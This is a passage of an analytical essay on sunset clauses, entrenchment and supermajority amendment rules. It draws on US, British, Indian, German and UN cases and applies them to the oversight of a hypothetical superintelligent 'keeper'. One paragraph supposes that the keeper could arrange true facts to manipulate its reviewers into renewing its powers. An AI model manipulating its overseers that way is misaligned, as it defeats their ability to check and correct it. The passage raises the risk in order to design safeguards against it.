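The Supreme Court has narrowed some of the prohibitions that Article I, Section 10 of the US Constitution places on states, and widened at least one. The section forbids states to "emit Bills of Credit", meaning paper money that rests on the state's own credit. In 1830 the Court struck down Missouri's loan certificates as bills of credit, but seven years later it allowed Kentucky to get much the same result through a state-owned bank, because the bank rather than the state had issued the notes. The section also bans "any" agreement between states without Congress's consent, but in 1893 the Court suggested that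 the ban concerned only agreements that might increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. The Court widened the ban on bills of attainder, which were originally acts of a legislature condemning someone to death without trial. In 1867 it applied the ban to a Missouri rule that kept priests from preaching unless they swore they had never supported the rebellion.

The contracts clause changed the most. Section 10 forbids any law "impairing the Obligation of Contracts", and it was aimed mainly at the debt relief that states gave struggling borrowers in the 1780s. Early judges widened it to protect land grants and a college's charter. Later judges let states override contracts to protect public health, safety and morals. In 1933, with farmers losing their land, Minnesota let courts postpone the loss of mortgaged property for up to two years if the borrower paid a reasonable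 rent. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Home Building & Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934) because it was temporary, reasonable and a response to an emergency. Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that the framers had written the clause during an emergency to stop states from granting this kind of relief.

Sutherland was probably right about the history, though the law saved many families from ruin. Since then the Contract Clause has worked more like a standard than a rule. Under the test the Court restated in 2018, a state may substantially impair a contract if it does so reasonably and for a significant public purpose. This shift was easier because "impairing" a contract was always a vaguer idea than coining money.

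The hypothesis therefore needs a correction. Bans on named acts seldom grow much, but they can shrink, or people can find ways around them, especially when obeying them becomes burdensome. Standards expand and contract with judges' views, and due process has grown a great deal over the long run. A few clauses from one country cannot establish a general law. The danger of shrinking still matters, because a ban on torture that gave way in emergencies would fail when governments most want to torture people.

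### What a list of acts misses

Article I, Section 10 of the U.S. Constitution forbade states to grant titles of nobility but let them permit slavery. The framers knew about slavery and left it alone for political reasons, so better foresight would not have led them to prohibit it. It took a civil war and the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 to ban slavery throughout the country.

The list also contained no ban on torturing suspects. In 1934 sheriff's deputies in Mississippi whipped Black farm workers until they confessed to murder, and a jury sentenced three men to death on those confessions. The protection against self-incrimination did not yet bind the states. In *Brown v. Mississippi* (1936) the Supreme Court threw out the convictions because the state had denied the men due process. As with the beaten thief on Saltmere, the list of named acts did not cover the abuse, so the Court relied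 on the open standard of due process.

A ban on whipping would have helped these men, but not the next victims. In 1944 the Court overturned a conviction from Tennessee, where officers working in relays had questioned a man for 36 hours without letting him sleep. A ban on "striking a prisoner" does not cover that method, which left no marks. People who want a confession have a reason to look for methods the list omits.

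Defenders of the wider commerce power can make a similar case. As Chief Justice William Rehnquist acknowledged in *Lopez*, businesses that had once been local had become national by the 1930s. A state that banned child labour on its own risked losing factories to its neighbours, so each state had less freedom in practice than in law. The commerce power also helped to end segregation. The Court had held in 1883 that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states but not private businesses, so Congress relied mainly on the commerce power when it banned segregation in restaurants and hotels in 1964. When a barbecue restaurant in Birmingham, Alabama, refused to seat Black customers, the Court upheld the law against it, partly because much of the restaurant's meat had come from outside the state.

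Both defences are strong. Interdependence justifies central power over whatever crosses borders, so the centre has less reason to interfere with an island that trades little with its neighbours. Abuse justifies central power within a community, even one with no trade at all. In *Brown* the judges used a very broad phrase to overturn only three convictions, and Mississippi went on governing itself, often very badly. A keeper could have both the broad phrase and the power to act on it everywhere at once. If its designers wanted it to prevent sleepless interrogation as well as whipping, they could have it enforce only a list of prohibitions and ask the communities to add new ones, but the prisoner in Tennessee would then have had to wait for their answer.

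## Sunset clauses and mandatory review

Designers who think a short list of prohibitions is too weak could give the keeper a broader power for a limited time. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Gersen (2007) notes in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary laws make up a significant part of the US Congress's work.

An ordinary law stays in force until a majority repeals it, so its opponents have to win a vote. With a sunset clause, its supporters have to win one to renew it. Suppose Saltmere and its neighbours have a joint council, which lets the keeper put sensors in private houses. If the power is permanent, islanders who hate the sensors need a majority on the council to get rid of them. If it expires after five years, they only have to stop the other side from winning a majority to renew it, so a deadlocked council would be enough to end it.

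Periodic review is weaker than a sunset clause, because it requires someone to reassess a power but does not end it. In Australia's Northern Territory, income management continued after an unfavourable evaluation, while the federal alcohol bans ended in 2022 because they reached their expiry date.

### State agencies in America

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and Texas and many other states followed from 1977. Eventually 36 states passed broad sunset laws, but by 1992 only 22 still used them. Legislators had found the reviews slow and expensive, and agencies and the trades they licensed lobbied hard to keep the agencies open.

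Texas kept its sunset system. SNAC's *Texas. Sunset Advisory Commission* explains that each agency must periodically show the legislature that it provides a necessary service effectively. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, has its own staff. It studies the agency and recommends whether to keep, change, merge or abolish it. If the legislature passes no law to continue the agency, it closes, though it may have up to a year to wind up. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021) counts 129 agencies due for review over twelve years, so the commission examines only some of them at a time.

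The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports 603 reviews since 1977. Texas abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 but moved or merged their work. That is about one abolition of either kind for every six reviews, and one outright abolition for every fourteen. Results from single sessions look similar. In 2001 the legislature continued 19 agencies, abolished one and transferred the work of another, according to *Summary of Sunset Legislation 77th Legislature* (2001). In 2007 it continued 14, abolished one and transferred the work of another.

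Counting abolished agencies misses part of the effect of sunset review. The commission says its reviews have also cut duplication and loosened the rules on many occupations. By its own estimate, it has returned $17 for every dollar spent on it since 1985. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset review as a bargaining tool, because a legislature that can credibly threaten to close an agency gains influence over what the agency does. An agency may change its practices before the vote even if it would probably survive.

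Other people can use the same threat for their own purposes. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that special interests have used sunset bills to enlarge the state, because legislators feel they must pass these bills. In 2017 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, wanted a law on which public toilets transgender people could use, and the need to renew the board helped him force a special session. Legislators then renewed the board, but his bill failed.

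### Britain's temporary terrorism law

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Within eight days Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was due to last six months. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, admitted that its powers were draconian. Police could hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge, and ministers could ban people from Great Britain without trial, which usually meant sending them to Northern Ireland.

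Parliament renewed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, then replaced it with similar Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, all of which needed regular votes to stay in force. Supporters won every vote for a quarter of a century. The debates were usually short, and few members wanted to risk blame for the next bombing. Lord Jellicoe, who reviewed the law in 1983, recommended dropping the words "Temporary Provisions" from its title because they were no longer accurate. In 1984 Parliament extended the arrest powers to international terrorism.

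Reviewers sometimes recommended giving up a power. In 1987 Viscount Colville advised ministers to stop banning people from Great Britain. They refused, and the power lasted until a new government let it lapse in 1998. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the remaining powers permanent and applied them to every kind of terrorism.

A later British power was allowed to lapse. In 2006 Parliament raised the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 28, but required a vote every year to keep the higher limit. Police held nobody for longer than 14 days after 2007, and in January 2011 the government let the limit fall back to 14 days. Ministers had good evidence about how much they were giving up, and the police could still hold suspects for a period that was long by European standards.

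### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act widened the government's surveillance powers, and sixteen of its sections were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006. The other two were a section on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and section 215, which covered orders for business records. Congress extended these two several times, usually close to the deadline.

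From 2006 the government used section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public and many members of Congress did not know this until the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the details in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the programme. It reported in 2014 that it had found no investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

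Both sections lapsed for about a day at the next deadline, in June 2015, before Congress restored them in a law that ended bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal that President Trump would sign. Congress has not restored them, although investigators could keep using them in investigations already under way at the time.

Fourteen of the sixteen sections became permanent. The other two survived for more than eighteen years and then lapsed, one of them after Congress had narrowed it. The expiry dates forced Congress to decide what to do about section 215 every few years, but the decision improved only after members learned from a leak how agencies were using the section.

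### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. When a target writes to an American, that exchange also goes into the database, which the FBI can search for a particular American without a warrant. Michigan Public (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme.

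Congress renewed section 702 unchanged in 2012 and with minor changes in 2018. In 2024 it renewed the section for two more years, with what Defense One (2026) describes as a number of reforms, but without the warrant rule that critics wanted. The 2024 law limited the power in some respects but also expanded it by widening the range of companies that had to help.

The FBI did change its behaviour. Its searches of Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to bureau figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The approaching deadline probably helped. Locke Step recounts in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* that in 2023, with renewal pending, the government released a court opinion documenting more than 278,000 improper searches, including searches on 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. But the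 FBI had already begun to tighten its rules, so the deadline cannot explain the whole change.

Renewal broke down in 2026. The table gives the main votes.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Five more years with some changes, or 18 months unchanged | The House blocked both, then agreed to an extension until 30 April |
| 29 April | Three more years with limited changes | Passed the House, 235 to 191 |
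| 30 April | A 45-day extension | Passed the House, 261 to 111, and became law |
| 5 June | Taking up the House's three-year bill | Failed in the Senate, 47 to 52 |
| 11 June | A three-week extension | Failed in the House, 198 to 218 |

These votes were only partly about surveillance. *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) describes Republicans who blocked the April bills because they worried about Americans' privacy. *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (KIOS, 2026) reports that the House leadership tried to win some of them over by adding a ban on a government digital currency to the three-year bill, which the Senate's Republican leader had called unacceptable. By June most House Democrats were refusing any extension unless Trump withdrew Bill Pulte, a housing official he had chosen as acting director of national intelligence.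 Locke Step counts nineteen Republicans who voted against the last extension because it had no warrant rule.

Section 702 expired on 12 June, but collection did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders already in force under the section continue until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

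Before the vote, some supporters had warned that surveillance would "go dark" on 12 June. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants a warrant rule, replied that Congress had planned for a lapse and that members should not let a false deadline rush them. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The government was still using the old court orders, so his testimony doesn't show that it can manage without section 702.

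By late November leading members of both parties wanted to renew the law before a new Congress took office. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that opponents, led by Senator Ron Wyden, were holding out for a warrant rule. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year since 1961. This would undo much of what a sunset clause achieves, because it would put the burden back on opponents, who would need to defeat the whole defence bill to stop the renewal.

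### Arguments over temporary laws

Gersen argues that temporary laws suit new risks because legislators often have to act before they know much, and an expiry date lets them decide again with better information. Kysar (2011) disagrees in *Lasting Legislation*, writing that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers neither more information nor more flexibility. The history of section 215 partly supports both. Congress made good use of new information in 2015, but the earlier deadlines had not produced any.

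Another objection is that a sunset clause makes bad laws easier to pass, because doubters accept a bill that they would reject if it were permanent. Dick Armey, the Republican leader in the House in 2001, insisted on expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act, and they probably reassured colleagues who had barely had time to read the bill. This objection is weak in an emergency. Parliament in 1974 and Congress in 2001 would almost certainly have passed something similar anyway, and a law with an end date was better than one without. The objection is stronger in calm times, when a keeper's supporters could propose sensors in every house as only a five-year trial.

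Once a law is in place, renewing it can become a formality. The political scientist John Finn, writing in 2010, valued sunset clauses in terrorism laws mainly because they give legislators a chance to deliberate, but he found that legislators often waste it. The legal scholar John Ip, who studied the same kind of law in 2013, also thought the benefits depended heavily on how seriously legislators took the review. Britain's yearly votes to renew its terrorism powers before 2000 are probably the clearest example of this. Even so, the annual debate made ministers defend the powers in public, and it gave the new government an easy way to drop one of them in 1998.

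Antonios Kouroutakis focuses more on who holds power. In *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), he argues that these clauses let a parliament give authority to the executive without losing it permanently. Of these arguments, his is the most relevant to a keeper, which would be a very strong executive. It assumes that the parliament can still refuse to renew the authority when it expires.

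Temporary laws also attract lobbyists. In an earlier article, Kysar argued that expiring tax breaks let politicians collect donations from the same companies at each renewal. A federal scheme that backs terrorism insurance, which Gersen uses as a case study, began in 2002 as a three-year measure. Congress has extended it four times, most recently until the end of 2027. Saltmere's council would not need bribes to keep the sensors, because people who worked as the keeper's inspectors, or who had come to feel safer, would turn up to every renewal hearing. People who merely disliked being watched might stop coming after the second or third.

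### Mandates without an end

Most of the United Nations' tasks have no expiry date. The UN's *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) counts more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and statements since 1946 that assigned tasks to UN bodies. Nearly 4,000 of these are active, meaning that UN departments cite them to justify their current budgets. More than 85% of the active ones contain no instructions on review or termination.

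More than 30% of the subjects of UN General Assembly resolutions in 1990 still had resolutions in 2024. Since 2010, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have repeated over 80% of the previous text. Some mandates, such as those for peacekeeping missions, have clear review procedures, but even these tend to be renewed by default. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Assembly that "effective reviews are the exception, not the rule," according to Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025).

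The UN has tried since 1954 to clear out old mandates. The last big attempt began in 2006, when governments set out to examine every mandate more than five years old, one at a time. The job proved unmanageable, and the UN says the same problems have grown worse since.

A 2025 UN report proposed putting expiry clauses in new resolutions, but governments chose a milder response, which the General Assembly adopted on 31 March 2026, according to IISD's *UNGA Strengthens Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*. Under the *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (2026), every new or renewed mandate should contain a review clause, ideally with a review every three to five years. Clauses that retire a mandate are needed only "as appropriate". If governments can't agree to change or end an existing mandate, it stays valid until the UN has fully carried it out or it reaches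 its own expiry date.

There are decent reasons for this caution. With 193 member states, any government could use a useful programme's renewal as leverage, as Patrick did with the Texas medical board. The UN's refugee agency started with a three-year mandate in 1951, and the Assembly kept renewing it until 2003, when it removed the time limit. Refugees still needed help, and the repeated votes had done little except create uncertainty. But the same caution protects mandates that no longer have a purpose. The resolution's planned review of existing mandates also generally exempts those that create institutions or set universal norms, and a keeper's mandate would do both.

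### What gives an expiry date force

In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt reports that sunset laws covering American state agencies are associated with the most consistent gains, though their size varies between states. He concludes that expiry dates become symbolic unless the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice.

The body that reviews a power should not be the one that holds it. Australia's federal government makes most of its regulations expire about ten years after registration, under a law in force since 2005. This removes many obsolete regulations, but the department that runs a scheme usually decides whether to remake its regulations. Parliament can disallow the new version but does not have to approve it. The system is therefore better at removing rules that nobody wants than at restraining a department that wants to keep its powers. Texas gives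 the job of review to a separate staff, and Britain had independent reviewers, but Colville's advice on exclusion shows that an outsider's report may have little effect for a decade.

Reviewers also need to know how officials have used a power. The British government could count the suspects it had held for more than 14 days, but Congress had no such count for phone records before 2013. A superintelligent keeper would know more about its own work than any reviewer could, and it might be able to present true facts in whatever order made renewal look wise. The council would need records that it could check without the keeper's help, such as a log of every time someone looked at a sensor and why.

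Reviews have to come at a rate that people can handle. Australia sets expiry dates by the age of each regulation, and the attorney-general can move some of them so that a department reviews related rules together. By contrast, *Why Do Legislatures Use Sunset Provisions?* (Dorssom, 2023) describes Senator Rick Scott's 2022 proposal that all US federal legislation should end after five years. Congress could hardly reconsider its whole body of law so often, so it would probably renew most of it in bulk. Idaho's regulations expired every year, and its legislature renewed them in one bill. The deadline was meant to strengthen the legislature, but in 2019 legislators quarrelled and went home without passing the bill. More than 8,000 pages of rules were about to expire, and the governor's office decided which ones to bring back.

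Most of all, legislators must be able to accept a lapse. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends more on whether key legislators find the underlying permanent policy acceptable than on the merits of the temporary one. If the alternative is terrible, they will renew almost anything. When Britain's 28-day limit ended, the alternative was 14 days. When section 702's last court orders run out, the alternative is slower surveillance that requires a judge's approval for each target. Section 702 also has a transition period, which makes a vote against renewal less frightening but also weakens the deadline.

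If Saltmere's council believed that ending the sensors would bring back beatings, it would renew the sensors every time. It could make refusing renewal easier by keeping a milder measure in reserve, such as a bell in each cell that a prisoner can ring to call the keeper.

### Voting rights and what should expire

The temporary laws discussed so far mostly gave governments power to watch or detain people. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 instead gave the US government a temporary power to protect people from their own states. Southern states had kept Black citizens from voting for generations, and whenever a court struck down one method, officials came up with another. To stop this, Section 5 of the Act required places with a history of discrimination to get approval, called preclearance, from the attorney general or a federal court in Washington before changing any voting rule, even the location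 of a polling station.

Preclearance was a drastic step, because a state normally doesn't need permission to pass a law. Congress first limited it to five years, then renewed it for five more in 1970, seven in 1975, and 25 in both 1982 and 2006. Before each renewal, members heard evidence that discrimination continued. The 2006 renewal passed the Senate by 98 votes to none, but the formula that decided which places needed permission still relied on tests and voting figures from 1964, 1968 and 1972. Updating it would have meant arguing over which states to add or release, and Congress avoided that.

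The Supreme Court warned in 2009 that the old formula raised serious constitutional questions. Congress did not change it, and in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) five of the nine justices struck it down. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress could not single out states on the basis of forty-year-old facts. Preclearance is still law, but without a formula it applies to almost no jurisdictions.

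Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered in dissent that the rule was still working. The Justice Department had objected to 626 proposed changes between 1982 and 2004, compared with 490 between 1965 and 1982. She wrote that throwing out preclearance because it worked was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Events soon gave her some support. Texas announced within hours that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked under preclearance. North Carolina passed voting restrictions that an appeals court later found had targeted Black voters "with almost surgical precision".

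Ginsburg was probably right that the protection was still needed, and Roberts was right that the formula was out of date. Updating the formula at renewal might have saved preclearance, although a Court sceptical of the rule could have found other faults. The renewals also grew longer, so Congress had fewer occasions to fix the formula.

The Act is still a useful model because Congress put an end date on the extra power to check laws in advance, but not on the prohibition that power helped enforce. The Constitution's ban on racial discrimination in voting has no expiry date, and neither does the section of the Act that lets people sue over discriminatory rules. If Saltmere's entire floor could expire, or if the keeper switched itself off on a fixed date, a deadlock on the council could leave prisoners unprotected. If only the sensors were temporary, the wardens would still be forbidden to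 beat anyone after the sensors came down, though the keeper would take longer to find out about a beating.

Local governments could also leave preclearance before the law expired. A place that had kept a clean record for ten years could ask a federal court in Washington to release it, and by 2013 nearly 200 had done so. Saltmere could earn the removal of its sensors in the same way, without waiting for every other island to improve. The court was separate from the department that ran preclearance, and Saltmere would need a judge at least as independent of the keeper.

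## Entrenched clauses and supermajority amendment

Saltmere's sensors could come down after a few years, but the ban on torture is supposed to last. Designers could try to secure it by entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, or impossible to change. They could also keep the list of prohibitions short by making new ones hard to add.

### Degrees of entrenchment

Germany's parliament can amend most of the country's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and has done so more than sixty times. But Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids any amendment affecting the division of the country into states, their basic role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state.

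The drafters had good reason to think a two-thirds rule was not enough. In March 1933 Hitler won a two-thirds vote for the law that let him govern without parliament, while communist deputies were in jail or in hiding.

The US Constitution relies mostly on high thresholds. Under Article V, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can call for a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. Article V also gave two subjects extra protection: no amendment could change the clauses on importing slaves and on direct taxes until 1808, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, can therefore keep as many senators as California, which has about 39 million.

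### Slavery behind an entrenched clause

The slave-trade clause stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and Article V stopped anyone from amending that clause in the meantime. States could still ban the trade, and most did. But South Carolina reopened its ports at the end of 1803, and over the next four years traders landed roughly 40,000 Africans there.

Congress banned the importation of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. The House passed the ban by 113 votes to five, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment*. The essay also offers the less flattering explanation that by then enough people were being born into slavery in the United States to supply the market. Nobody can say whether an amendment would have ended the trade sooner, but the entrenched clause made it pointless to propose one.

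Congress tried to go further in March 1861, after seven southern states had seceded. By two-thirds votes, it approved an amendment to forbid any future amendment that would let Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War ended the effort to ratify it. It would have been the Thirteenth Amendment, but the one ratified under that number in 1865 abolished slavery.

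Entrenchment protects whatever the drafters choose to entrench, including their worst compromises. The US Constitution's entrenched protection of the slave trade at least expired in 1808. The designers of a superintelligent protector could likewise entrench the first version of its minimal protections for a generation, then let the communities reconsider them. That would be risky for the ban on torture, which might come up for reconsideration when support for it is weak.

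### How judges extend an entrenched text

India's constitution lets Parliament amend it, in most cases by a two-thirds vote of the members present, and its text exempts no part from amendment. In the early 1970s Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged laws that limited how much land the monastery could hold. In April 1973 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to six, that Parliament could amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, but could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". That phrase does not appear in the constitution, and the judges in the majority did not agree on what it covered.

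In 1975, during a state of emergency, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government amended the constitution to stop the courts from reviewing her disputed election. The Supreme Court struck down that provision, partly because free and fair elections belonged to the constitution's basic structure. The next year Parliament passed an amendment declaring that its power to amend had no limits. In 1980 the Court struck that down too, holding that a limited power of amendment was itself part of the basic structure.

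Later rulings added more. In 2015 the judges annulled an amendment that would have given ministers and outsiders a share in choosing senior judges. Parliament had passed it almost unanimously, and more than half the states had ratified it. Four of the five judges held that it damaged judicial independence, which they considered part of the basic structure. They may have been right about the danger, but they were also protecting judges' control over judicial appointments.

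An explicit eternity clause can grow in a similar way if its wording is vague. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court reasoned that killing the innocent passengers would treat them as mere objects and violate their dignity. Because the eternity clause protects dignity, parliament could not reverse that judgment by amendment. A large enough majority can correct the judges by amending an ordinary right, but their reading of a vague, unamendable clause is final. If Saltmere's floor entrenched "dignity" rather than a ban on striking prisoners, the keeper or its court would gain the same final say over what dignity requires.

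### How much amendment rules matter

Most constitutions do not last long, even if some of their clauses are meant to be permanent. The conclusion of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) puts the predicted life expectancy of a national constitution since 1789 at nineteen years, the same limit Thomas Jefferson proposed. War and political crisis partly explain how long constitutions last, but so does their design. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, went into more detail and involved more groups.

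Norway's constitution, adopted in 1814, is one of the few to have lasted more than a century. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports Ginsburg and Melton's finding that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100, and their view that the Norwegian constitution's greatest strength was how easy it was to change. The original text barred Jews from the country, and parliament removed that ban in 1851. The constitution is easy to change only in relative terms, since an amendment needs two-thirds of parliament, and an election has to take place between the proposal and the vote.

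These findings concern whether a constitution survives as a whole. By that measure, a minimal set of protections that grew from one prohibition to forty over a century would count as a success, though Saltmere might disagree.

Amendment rules may also have less effect than their designers expect. Ginsburg and Melton (2014) argued in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* that the formal rule predicts change less well than "amendment culture", the shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. They had no direct measure of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy.

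The Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* scores democracies on how difficult their formal amendment procedures are. Switzerland (4.75) and Australia (4.65) both rank near the top. Yet the Swiss have amended their 1999 constitution dozens of times, while Australians have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them since 1901.

The measure of culture is weak, though. As *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* observes, it gives the United States a completely frozen culture because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. But amending the Articles required every state to agree, and single states had blocked proposals that the others wanted, so in that case the measure seems to reflect the old amendment rule rather than culture.

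*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* finds signs of the same problem elsewhere. Most of the democracies it examines kept much the same amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so a steady amendment rate could reflect steady rules. It also uses simulated data to show that adding the past rate to such statistical models can hide real effects of the rules. Tarabar and Young (2021), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, measured culture with survey-based indices instead and found that the past rate was no longer a robust predictor.

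In *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Tsebelis (2021) built a new index of amendment difficulty for 94 democracies and weighted amendments by importance. Countries with rigid rules made fewer significant amendments. The effect of flexible rules was less predictable, since a country that can easily amend its constitution may not want to. This is the more convincing result, and it suggests that a high threshold would slow additions to the floor, while under a low one additions would depend on what the communities wanted.

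### Change through interpretation

A high threshold for amendment may stop changes to the text while judges go on changing its meaning. Judges who expect to be overruled by amendment have a reason to stay close to what lawmakers want, but they lose that reason when amendment is nearly impossible. People who want change also learn to go to court.

The US Constitution is the usual example of one that is hard to amend. Albert (2015), in *Is the Constitution of Canada the World's Most Difficult to Amend?*, counted more than 11,000 proposed amendments since 1789 and 27 ratified, the latest in 1992. Justice Antonin Scalia, quoted in Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, calculated that less than 2% of the population could block an amendment. "It ought to be hard, but not that hard," he said. Meanwhile, the meaning of "commerce" and "due process" changed greatly. Amending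 the European Convention on Human Rights takes the agreement of dozens of governments, and there too judges changed how the text is read, by developing the living-instrument doctrine.

But judicial reinterpretation can itself discourage amendment. An essay in Law & Liberty argues that people won't work for new wording if they expect creative judges to reinterpret it. Judges can also make an amendment seem unnecessary. The Equal Rights Amendment, which Congress proposed in 1972 to guarantee equality between the sexes, fell three states short of ratification. In the decade after Congress proposed it, the Supreme Court struck down many laws that discriminated by sex, and Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* accepts that this made it harder to argue that the amendment would change much in law.

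India fits poorly with the simple claim that constitutions that are harder to amend undergo more informal change, such as reinterpretation by courts. Parliament has amended the constitution more than a hundred times, yet the Supreme Court made one of the boldest interpretive moves in any democracy, in response to amendments that it thought were coming too easily. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, consider it "far from clear" that difficult amendment leads to more informal change. They point out that Britain, which has no entrenched constitution, still changes its basic rules cautiously because politicians restrain themselves.

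Political deadlock can prevent amendment just as a high voting threshold can. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) notes that lawyers also treat some ordinary American statutes as practically unamendable, including the Voting Rights Act, whose outdated formula Congress failed to fix. If a council of communities could change the floor by simple majority but never managed to agree, it would leave as much to the keeper's interpretation as a council that needed a two-thirds vote.

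### For and against supermajorities

The American law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport give the fullest defence of supermajority rules in *Originalism and the Good Constitution* (2013). They argue that a proposal needing two-thirds or three-quarters support has to attract people with different interests, so partisan measures tend to fail. Because an entrenched rule will last a long time, voters can't be sure who will benefit from it later, which encourages them to choose fair rules. McGinnis and Rappaport also argue that judges should keep to a provision's original meaning, because a meaning updated by judges hasn't won the broad support that the original did.

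They concede that the original process was badly flawed because it excluded women and almost all Black Americans, but argue that later amendments corrected much of the damage. But the amendments that ended slavery and promised equal protection passed only after a civil war, with heavy pressure on the defeated states to ratify them.

In *Counting the Many* (2014), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that supermajority rules fail to treat voters as equals because they give more weight to those who prefer the status quo. With a hundred voters and a two-thirds rule, 34 opponents defeat 66 supporters. The minority that gains this veto may also be powerful. In the United States before the Civil War, high thresholds protected slaveholders far more than slaves. Schwartzberg would rather slow majorities down, for example with delays and repeated votes, and then let them decide.

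Her objection has some force when communities vote on what the floor includes. Suppose 60 of 100 communities want to ban imprisonment without a hearing, and the rule requires 67. The ban fails, and the man in Saltmere's cell stays there. He had no vote, because the wardens cast Saltmere's. But McGinnis and Rappaport's argument is stronger for additions that override a community's way of life, since without a supermajority rule a bare majority of communities could rewrite the laws of the rest every year.

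### What a two-thirds rule stops

A simple calculation shows how much protection a threshold gives. Suppose 100 communities vote on a new prohibition, and each has a 55% chance of voting for it, independently of the others. If passing it takes m votes, the probability of success is the sum, for every k from m to 100, of

C(100, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(100−k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k communities out of 100. The table gives the results for three thresholds, along with the chance that at least one of 100 separate proposals succeeds.

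| Votes needed | One proposal, 55% support | At least one of 100 proposals, 55% support | One proposal, 70% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 (simple majority) | 81.7% | Almost certain | Over 99.9% |
| 67 (two-thirds) | 0.98% | 62.5% | 77.9% |
| 75 (three-quarters) | 0.003% | 0.3% | 16.3% |

A single proposal with lukewarm support has about an 82% chance of passing under a simple majority rule and about a 1% chance under a two-thirds rule. But the chance that 100 such proposals all fail under the two-thirds rule is 0.9902^100, or about 37.5%, so the floor is more likely than not to gain at least one prohibition. The same is true of one proposal that returns every year for a century, if the communities decide afresh each time. A three-quarters rule almost removes this danger.

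Both rules are less effective against a general change of opinion. If support rises from 55% to 70% everywhere, a proposal becomes about eighty times more likely to pass under the two-thirds rule. Real communities are not independent, because they follow the same news and react to the same scandals. Under a single keeper, they would also all read the same reports about cruelty. If concepts of harm widen in all of them together, most of the resulting proposals will pass under the two-thirds rule.

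The figures also depend on the assumption that proposals arrive at random. Campaigners would choose the proposals most likely to win and wait for a good moment, as Scoble did after Phulmoni Dossee's death.

### Making prohibitions harder to add than to remove

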